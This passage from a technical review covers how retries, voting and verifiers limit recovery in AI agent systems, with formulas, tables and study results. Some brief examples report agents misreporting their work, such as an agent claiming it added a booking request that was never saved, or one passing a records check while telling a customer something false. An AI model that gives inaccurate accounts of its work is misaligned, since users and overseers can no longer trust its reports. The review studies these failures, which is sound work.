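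Random picking is a weak baseline, however, because a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong option that two people who had never met would often both choose. Agreement on wrong answers also differs from the number used in the retry formula, which is how often both models fail, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Two models could give the same wrong answer every time they both fail, yet rarely fail on the same question.

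More recent results from agents are mixed. In Rupawalla's task about returned shipments, all four models tended to make the same mistake, so switching between them would rarely have helped. But in the task of dividing money among three partners, switching from Gemini 4 Argon or Grok 4.7 to Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol would have solved the problem immediately.

### Changing a retry by the same model

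Raising the temperature is the easiest change. It helps when the most likely token is wrong but hurts when that token is right. With two candidate tokens, temperature $T$ turns odds of $a$ to 1 into odds of $a^{1/T}$ to 1. Suppose an agent has to write a tool call with one misleading choice, where it picks the right token only 1% of the time, and 20 routine tokens that it gets right 99.9% of the time each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of a correct call from 1% to 5%. But if the call has only the 20 routine tokens, the same change lowers that chance from 98% to 54%.

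The supplies task has both kinds of call. With the figures above, retries at the normal temperature would fix about 80 of every 200 first failures, nearly all of them garbled calls. Retries at the higher temperature would fix about 49, because they would fix five more misreadings but 35 fewer garbled calls. It would be better to retry once at the normal temperature and raise the temperature only if that retry also fails.

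More varied output may not mean more varied solutions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it was trained on. Changing the temperature, a related sampling setting or the prompt did not solve this. Wu and colleagues measured variety rather than whether a model succeeds after a failure, and the models they tested are now old.

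Rewording the prompt has the same trade-off between variety and quality. Agent A from the first example has a success rate of 70% and a $\rho$ of 0.8. If a reworded prompt lowers the success rate to 65% and leaves $\rho$ the same, it beats a blind retry only if the correlation between the two prompts' success rates is below about 0.87. An equally good prompt only needs a correlation below 1. This favours small changes that keep the instructions clear over strange prompts meant to make the model's output more varied.

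Forcing the agent to take a different approach changes more than its wording, but the results are not encouraging. In the workflow experiment by Xu and colleagues, 90 of the 108 failures came from checkpoints where all three ways of recovering failed both times. Changing the approach could therefore have recovered at most 18 failures, or 17%, compared with the 9% that succeeded when the researchers repeated the same approach. In Gumaan's office tasks, stopping a small model from repeating a failed call made it write other calls, but it didn't solve any more tasks.

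Switching to a better harness can help. In Srinivasan and colleagues' data, Qwen3.5 solved 47% of tasks with SWE-agent and 33% with OpenHands, so SWE-agent must be able to recover at least 21% of OpenHands's failures ($0.14/0.67$), about twice as many as another attempt with OpenHands. Switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands is better than another attempt with SWE-agent only if the correlation between the two harnesses is below about 0.68. The measured rank correlation was 0.67 and is probably lower than the true one, so there is no good reason to try OpenHands after SWE-agent fails.

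### Training that narrows the range of attempts

How much a model's attempts vary also depends on its training. Many developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that the range of problems a model can solve at all often shrinks as this training goes on. The training made successful lines of reasoning more frequent, but the base model (the model before this training) could already produce them. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning.

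As an extreme example, suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time, and training turns it into a model that always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Its single-attempt success rate rises from 10% to 60%. But with 50 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99 or 100 problems, while the trained model still solves 60. A retry after a failure succeeds 10% of the time before training and never after it. An operator who gets one attempt is better off with the trained model, but one with a reliable verifier and a large budget might prefer the base model.

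*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. The sequence could plausibly matter because a model that never solves a problem gets the same reward for every attempt and has nothing to learn from. Training on easier problems of the same kind can raise its success rate on the hard problem above zero, which makes the hard problem useful for training. Narrowing would then result from how developers choose the problems, not from an inherent limit of the method.

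Developers can also change the goal of the training from pass@1 to pass@k. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times that increase. With $k = 8$, this factor is 5.6 for a problem with $p = 0.05$, 0.06 for one with $p = 0.5$, and less than a millionth for one with $p = 0.9$. Training for pass@8 therefore concentrates on problems that the model almost never solves, and gives it hardly any reason to become reliable on those it solves half the time. That suits a mathematics system with a proof checker, but it is the wrong goal for an agent that issues refunds and gets only one attempt.

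It is hard to tell how much narrowing affects current agents. The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra on ThinkingBox's office tasks fits what narrowing would produce, but the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5 does not. Too much else changed between these models to attribute either result to reinforcement learning.

### Discarding suspect answers

A system can throw away attempts that look likely to be wrong instead of making attempts more varied. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that does this. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER had to get every one right.

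MAKER makes separate calls to the model GPT-4.1 mini for every move. Each call contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The system keeps sampling replies until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and there is only one wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

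$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Meyerson and colleagues used $k = 3$. If the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, and voting solves the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that all moves are equally easy. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one move, the right answer wins the vote only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reply. One such move would probably ruin the run. Eckhardt and Lee had pointed out the same danger in majority votes between programs. If more than half of all programmers get an input wrong, adding more versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

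To reduce this risk, MAKER discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or not in the required format, and samples a new one. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes reasoned in circles, and that badly formatted replies were often a sign of the same problem. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones. Suppose that on the difficult move above, all the wrong replies are long and all the right ones are short. Discarding the long replies would then make every counted vote right, and each vote would take two and a half calls on average.

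The system solved the puzzle without error. To find out what discarding suspect replies contributed, Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such moves at most. There were many more when they allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them. Discarding these suspect replies removed some of the double errors. It made little difference to the average error rate, because few replies were suspect, so it helped mainly on the moves where errors tended to repeat.

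Some errors repeated in the full million moves, though no repeats had shown up in an earlier, smaller check. In that check, which compared two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But at an error rate of around one in 1,000, each run contained only about ten errors. Even if a quarter of errors repeated, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no repeats among ten.

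MAKER's task was unusually well suited to this method. The prompt contained the correct strategy, every step was tiny, and answers could be compared by exact match. An agent that repairs software has no such strategy, and it can misread an instruction yet still give a short, well-formatted reply that raises no suspicion. Even in the puzzle, discarding suspicious replies didn't make all moves equally easy. Most were settled after three votes, but one took 18 rounds of sampling, for no obvious reason. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt or adding some noise to it, so that the model doesn't start from the same unlucky wording every time, but they haven't tested either.

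## How does the choice of verifier limit what retries can recover?

In a retry loop, the verifier must detect failed attempts to trigger a rollback, and it must stop the loop at a correct attempt. Pass@k is calculated as if the verifier always did both. A verifier that makes mistakes leaves some failures without a retry and ends some retry loops on incorrect work. Both problems are worst at the steps the agent nearly always gets wrong.

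### Why more retries don't make accepted work more reliable

Suppose the verifier accepts correct work with probability $t$ and wrong work with probability $f$. At a checkpoint with success rate $p$, an attempt is correct and accepted with probability $pt$, and wrong but accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. If the agent retries until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted work is correct is

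$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

The number of retries does not appear in this formula because every retry produces correct and false acceptances in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026) calls this limit the precision ceiling in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*.

With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$, accepted work is correct 96% of the time at a checkpoint with $p = 0.7$, but only 33% of the time at one with $p = 0.05$. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same result as odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is correct by $t/f$, which is 9.5 here, so odds of 7 to 3 ($p = 0.7$) become about 22 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 ($p = 0.05$) become 1 to 2.

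The effective recovery probability is the chance that a failed step ends up right after detection, rollback, retries and acceptance. The verifier has to reject the failed attempt first, which it does with probability $1-f$. If $a = pt + (1-p)f$ is the chance that it accepts any given attempt, then with up to $r$ retries the effective recovery probability is

$$(1-f)\cdot\frac{pt}{a}\cdot\left[1-(1-a)^r\right].$$

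At the checkpoint with $p = 0.7$, this is 60% with one retry and 86% with unlimited retries. At the checkpoint with $p = 0.05$, it is 4% with one retry and 30% with unlimited retries.

The next table applies the same verifier to the earlier example of 500 easy checkpoints ($p = 0.9$) and 500 hard ones ($p = 0.1$). The figures are rounded.

| Attempts allowed | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
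|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 50 | 475 |
| 2 | 571 | 87 | 341 |
| 5 | 659 | 162 | 180 |
| Unlimited | 751 | 249 | 0 |

About 10% of the work accepted at the first attempt is wrong, compared with 42% of the work accepted on retries. Nearly all of these false successes come from the hard checkpoints. Their effect on the success rate is limited when there are few attempts. Iyengar proves that with $N$ attempts, the success rate is at most $Nf$ lower than it would be if the verifier never accepted wrong work. With three attempts and an $f$ of 1%, the loss is at most three percentage points.

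In the supplies task, a mistaken verifier hides failures that a perfect one would expose. With unlimited retries and a perfect verifier, 54.7% of orders succeed, and the other 45.3% get stuck on a step that never passes, where the harness can call in a person. With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$, the verifier eventually accepts every hopeless step, after ten attempts on average. According to *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), if each of $n$ steps ends in accepted wrong work with probability $q$, the chain fails with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. With this verifier, 52.4% of orders come out right, almost as many as with a perfect one, but the agent submits the other 47.6% with a mistake. A limit of three attempts would be safer, because the verifier would then accept only 27% of the hopeless steps.

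### Failures that never lead to a retry

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) measured how many failures a verifier misses. Two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, each attempted 72 tasks: 40 programming problems, 16 database queries and 16 shell scripts. Whether to retry depended on simple public checks, such as the examples in the problem description. A fuller set of hidden tests then showed which answers were correct.

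| | Ornith | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 35 | 32 |
| Of these, accepted by the public checks | 17 | 9 |
| Of these, rejected and retried | 18 | 23 |
| Correct after one fresh retry | 6 | 5 |

The effective recovery probability was therefore 17% for Ornith and 16% for Gemma. Even if every retry had succeeded, Ornith would have got at most 76.4% of tasks right and Gemma at most 87.5%, because the other failures never triggered a retry. The public checks were weak partly because 16 of the 40 programming problems had no runnable examples. For those, the checks confirmed only that the program loaded and contained the right function.

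Rykhtik also had the models repair each rejected answer instead of starting over. Across both kinds of second attempt, the checks accepted 15 of Ornith's answers, and 8 of those (53%) were wrong, compared with 31% of the first answers they had accepted. The formula predicts this increase when mostly hard tasks remain. Gemma's accepted answers did not show the same increase (2 of 13 second attempts were wrong, compared with 9 of 49 first answers), but the numbers are small.

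An agent's own report is an even weaker check. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, as the traveller discovers at check-in.

On ThinkingBox's office tasks, 67% of failed runs showed the three signs of completion described earlier (a normal ending, a changed record and no error from the last tool call). Across all 121,680 runs, 34% succeeded, so even if every successful run showed all three signs, only 44% of the runs that looked finished would be correct.

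Checking the records can catch failures that the signs miss. Li and colleagues found that the final database was wrong in 99% of failed runs. In 78%, a field held the wrong value, and in 25%, a required change was missing. In 43%, the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, such as a duplicate ticket, so a verifier needs to check for unrequested changes as well as the requested one.

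Comparing the final state with a known correct one catches all of these. It also accepts any route to the right result, whereas a check on the sequence of tool calls would reject an agent that looked up the ticket before the booking. However, in 477 of the 507 tasks the verifier checks only the records, so an agent can make the right change, tell the customer something false and still pass. The method also needs an answer key, which a real support desk doesn't have.

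### Why the best number of attempts is often small

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) drew attention to this problem by testing whether a cheap, weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its program passed the tests, as many researchers then hoped. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, as the verifier. To find out which accepted programs were correct, they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have the same problems but many more tests. They sampled most models at least 200 times per problem on HumanEval and 50 times on MBPP.

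Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. In one HumanEval problem, the program must return only the positive numbers in a list. One solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no number of retries could bring those models up to GPT-4o's level.

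Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a score of 1, each accepted wrong program a penalty, and each problem where no program passed a score of 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even though making more attempts carried no penalty. The best limit was also often below ten for other penalties and models. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

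The formula explains why the limit is so low. Let an accepted mistake cost $C$ times what a correct result is worth. Another attempt adds $pt$ in expected benefit and $C(1-p)f$ in expected cost, so it is worth making only if

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{Cf}{t}.$$

With $t = 0.95$, $f = 0.1$ and $C = 4$, $p$ must be above 30% for a retry to be worthwhile. If all values of $p$ are equally common, the average $p$ is 50% before the first attempt, 35% after one rejection and 26% after two, so one retry is worthwhile and a second is not. With $C = 8$, the threshold rises to 46%, and even the first retry does more harm than good.

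False positives can also help when many problems share one budget. Meir and colleagues simulated imperfect verifiers with a system that retries each problem until the verifier accepts an answer. False positives made the system leave hard problems sooner, so at intermediate budgets it solved more problems in total. Deliberately giving up on hard problems has the same benefit without accepting wrong answers.

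The models in the 2024 experiment are now old, but later work has found similar limits with newer ones. Iyengar repeated part of the experiment on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and a set of competition problems, and found that fixed tests accept wrong answers from stronger models more often than wrong answers from weaker ones. This seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues because the two studies define "false positive rate" differently. Iyengar measures $f$, the share of wrong answers that the tests accept, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

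Both can be true at once. Suppose a weak model has $p = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$, a strong one has $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, and the tests accept all correct work. Wrong answers then make up 19% of the weak model's accepted work but only 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes so few mistakes. On a task where both have a 5% chance of success, however, wrong answers would make up 66% of the weak model's accepted work and 85% of the strong model's. Most retries after a failure are on tasks like that, so a better agent may need a stricter verifier.

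Verifiers for agents' code have also improved less than one might hope. In public data on SWE-bench Verified, a verifier scored a correct code change above a wrong one for the same issue 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Iyengar found that pooling changes from different issues raised this to 79%, because easier issues tend to get higher scores. The 75% figure is the relevant one for a retry loop, since all the attempts are at the same task.

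### Voting when there is no verifier

Without a verifier, a system can make many attempts and return the most common answer. Bay and Yearick prove that this works only on problems where the correct answer is the model's most likely one. As the number of attempts grows, the most common answer converges to the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With 256 attempts, the right answer is practically certain to appear, but a vote that picks the most common answer selects it only about 3% of the time. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over many values instead, the right one would nearly always win, even though most attempts would still be wrong.

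Bay and Yearick measured the gap in public records of a small Llama model that tried each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 256 times. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting returned the correct answer on only 45%, and it had nearly reached 45% by 64 attempts. Voting was much better than a single attempt, which succeeded about 27% of the time. The model was right in most of its attempts on only 20% of the problems, so on more than half of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer won without a majority.

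A larger Llama model did better on easier school mathematics. Voting returned the correct answer to 87% of the problems, and at least one attempt was correct on every problem. On harder competition problems, Iyengar found that the same model's voting accuracy stayed near 43%, while the share of problems it solved at least once reached 98%.

Voting fails on the same systematic mistakes that make retries fail. In the banking task about returned shipments, 23 of 32 attempts by four different models paid the customer the same wrong amount, so a vote among all 32 would have chosen that amount by a large majority. Agents also seldom produce short answers that are easy to compare. Two correct repairs of the same program may differ in every line, so a vote would count them as different answers.

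### Judges with the agent's blind spots

A model can verify another agent's work or its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested self-verification on questions about medical images. The odds that a model misjudged an answer were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct. At that odds ratio, a model that rejected 5% of its correct answers would accept about 75% of its wrong ones. Its acceptance of an answer would multiply the odds that the answer was correct by only about 1.3.

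Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 others' answers to exam questions without an answer key. They measured each pair's similarity by how often the two models agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because strong models resemble strong judges, but the relationship remained significant for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

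In one example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the same questions were multiple-choice, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama got 51%. If Qwen2.5-7B was no more accurate in free text, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so better judges may not solve the problem.

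A panel of judges from different companies may be no more accurate than its best member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

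The judges tended to be wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, nine judges with this correlation are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

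Kohli estimates that nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. That estimate is probably too high a standard, because the simulation sorted questions into only three levels of difficulty, and people disagreed on many of the questions. The comparison with the best single judge doesn't depend on the estimate. Agreement among the nine judges still had some value. When they all gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, but they were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 questions.

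Adding judges can make accepted work less reliable. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight judges. A majority vote accepts these answers, whereas a single judge might reject them. In a hypothetical example, each judge accepts any correct answer with probability 0.9. Each judge also accepts 40% of the wrong answers with probability 0.7, and the other 60% with probability 0.05. One judge then accepts 90% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones, while a majority vote of a very large panel accepts 100% and 40%. If 30% of attempts are correct, moving from one judge to the panel lowers the share of accepted work that is correct from 55% to 52%. In Iyengar's data, extra judges made accepted work less reliable on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

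*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) lets $f$ vary between wrong answers instead of treating it as a constant. An average $f$ of 10% could mean that every wrong answer has a 10% chance of getting through each time, or that the verifier has a blind spot at one checkpoint in ten, where it always accepts wrong work, and never accepts it at the others. In the first case, a second, independent check cuts $f$ to 1%, but in the second, repeating the check changes nothing.

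With unlimited retries, though, concentrated verifier errors are better than spread-out ones. At checkpoints with $p = 0.05$, only 33% of accepted work is correct if the errors are spread out. If they are concentrated, the verifier is perfect at nine checkpoints in ten, where the agent can safely keep trying, and about 90% of accepted work is correct overall. Most of the remaining failures pass the verifier on the first attempt, so they never trigger a retry.

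Real verifiers seem closer to the concentrated case. Stroebl and colleagues traced most of their false positives to a subset of problems with poor tests, and Iyengar's judges often accepted the same wrong answers. Using an average $f$ in the formula may therefore understate how well long series of retries work and overstate how much extra checks help.

### Comparing verifiers

*AgentProofBench* (2026) compares two ways a model can check the work of web agents. It can write a program that can check any number of results, or it can judge each result directly. On 99 failed and 36 successful final states, the programs accepted 3.5% of the failures and the direct judgments accepted 31.7%. But the programs also accepted only 77.8% of the successes, compared with 98.6% for the direct judgments.

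The table shows how such error rates would affect an agent that retries until the verifier accepts. Only the two rows from *AgentProofBench* come from the same cases, so the others are rough guides. The last two columns apply average error rates at a single checkpoint.

| Verifier | Wrong work accepted | Correct work accepted | Accepted work that is correct if $p = 0.7$ | If $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
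| Three signs of completion (Li and colleagues) | 67% | at most 100% | at most 78% | at most 7% |
| Public example checks (Rykhtik) | 28–49% | 100% | 83–89% | 10–16% |
| Direct judgment by a model (*AgentProofBench*) | 32% | 99% | 88% | 14% |
| Program written by a model (*AgentProofBench*) | 3.5% | 78% | 98% | 54% |
| Proof checker | 0% | varies | 100% | 100% |

However, at $p = 0.05$, an agent would need about 14 attempts on average before the program accepted one, compared with about three for the direct judgment. The programs were also less accurate on a set of naturally occurring results, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct work accepted and wrong work rejected) of 92.1%, compared with 99.0% for direct judgments. At that accuracy, the model accepted at most about 2% of the wrong work in that set, but a model judge's error rate on ordinary failures is a poor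 guide to its error rate on subtle ones.

An agent can recover from an occasional false rejection by producing another correct attempt, but not if the verifier rejects every correct solution to the task. Stroebl and colleagues noted this exception and thought it unclear whether it happens in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that it does. In one batch of 222 programs that a model wrote to check agents' work, about a third rejected everything, and these accounted for more than 93% of false rejections. On a task with such a verifier, retries use up the whole budget however good the agent is. Running the verifier once on a known correct result would expose the fault.

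Tests that an agent writes for itself have the opposite weakness, because they leave out whatever the agent overlooked. The company Turing describes an agent that built a database with several copies of the data. Such a database has to record each deletion, so that a copy that missed it doesn't bring the entry back. The agent's database never checked those records, so deleted entries reappeared. All 14 of the agent's own tests passed five times in a row, so they would never have triggered a retry.

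Proof checkers are the best verifiers in both respects. They accept only valid proofs, and their verdicts don't depend on the agent's beliefs because they mechanically check each step against fixed rules. More retries therefore can't get an invalid proof accepted, and pass@k measures what the agent can achieve in k attempts. The agent may still prove the wrong theorem if a person or a model translates the problem into formal language incorrectly.

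Few tasks have a formal statement. For proofs written in ordinary language, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) builds a verifier that focuses on catching wrong solutions. One part proposes errors, and another votes 16 times on whether each is real. Searching smaller pieces of the proof caught more wrong solutions at first, but the improvement levelled off.

Several weak verifiers can make a strong one if their errors are independent. Suppose a harness accepted work only when both the program and the direct judgment from *AgentProofBench* accepted it. With independent errors, the pair would accept 1.1% of wrong work and 77% of correct work, and at $p = 0.05$ the share of accepted work that is correct would rise to 78%. But the same model wrote the program and made the judgments, so the real share is probably lower.

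For the supplies task, a second model that reads the instructions may misread the line about boxes just as the agent did, and approve 12 single pens every time. A simple rule that compares each quantity with what the department ordered in earlier months doesn't depend on that line, so it could catch the mistake even if both models make it. The rule would wrongly flag some unusual orders, and it doesn't use any information from the catalogue.
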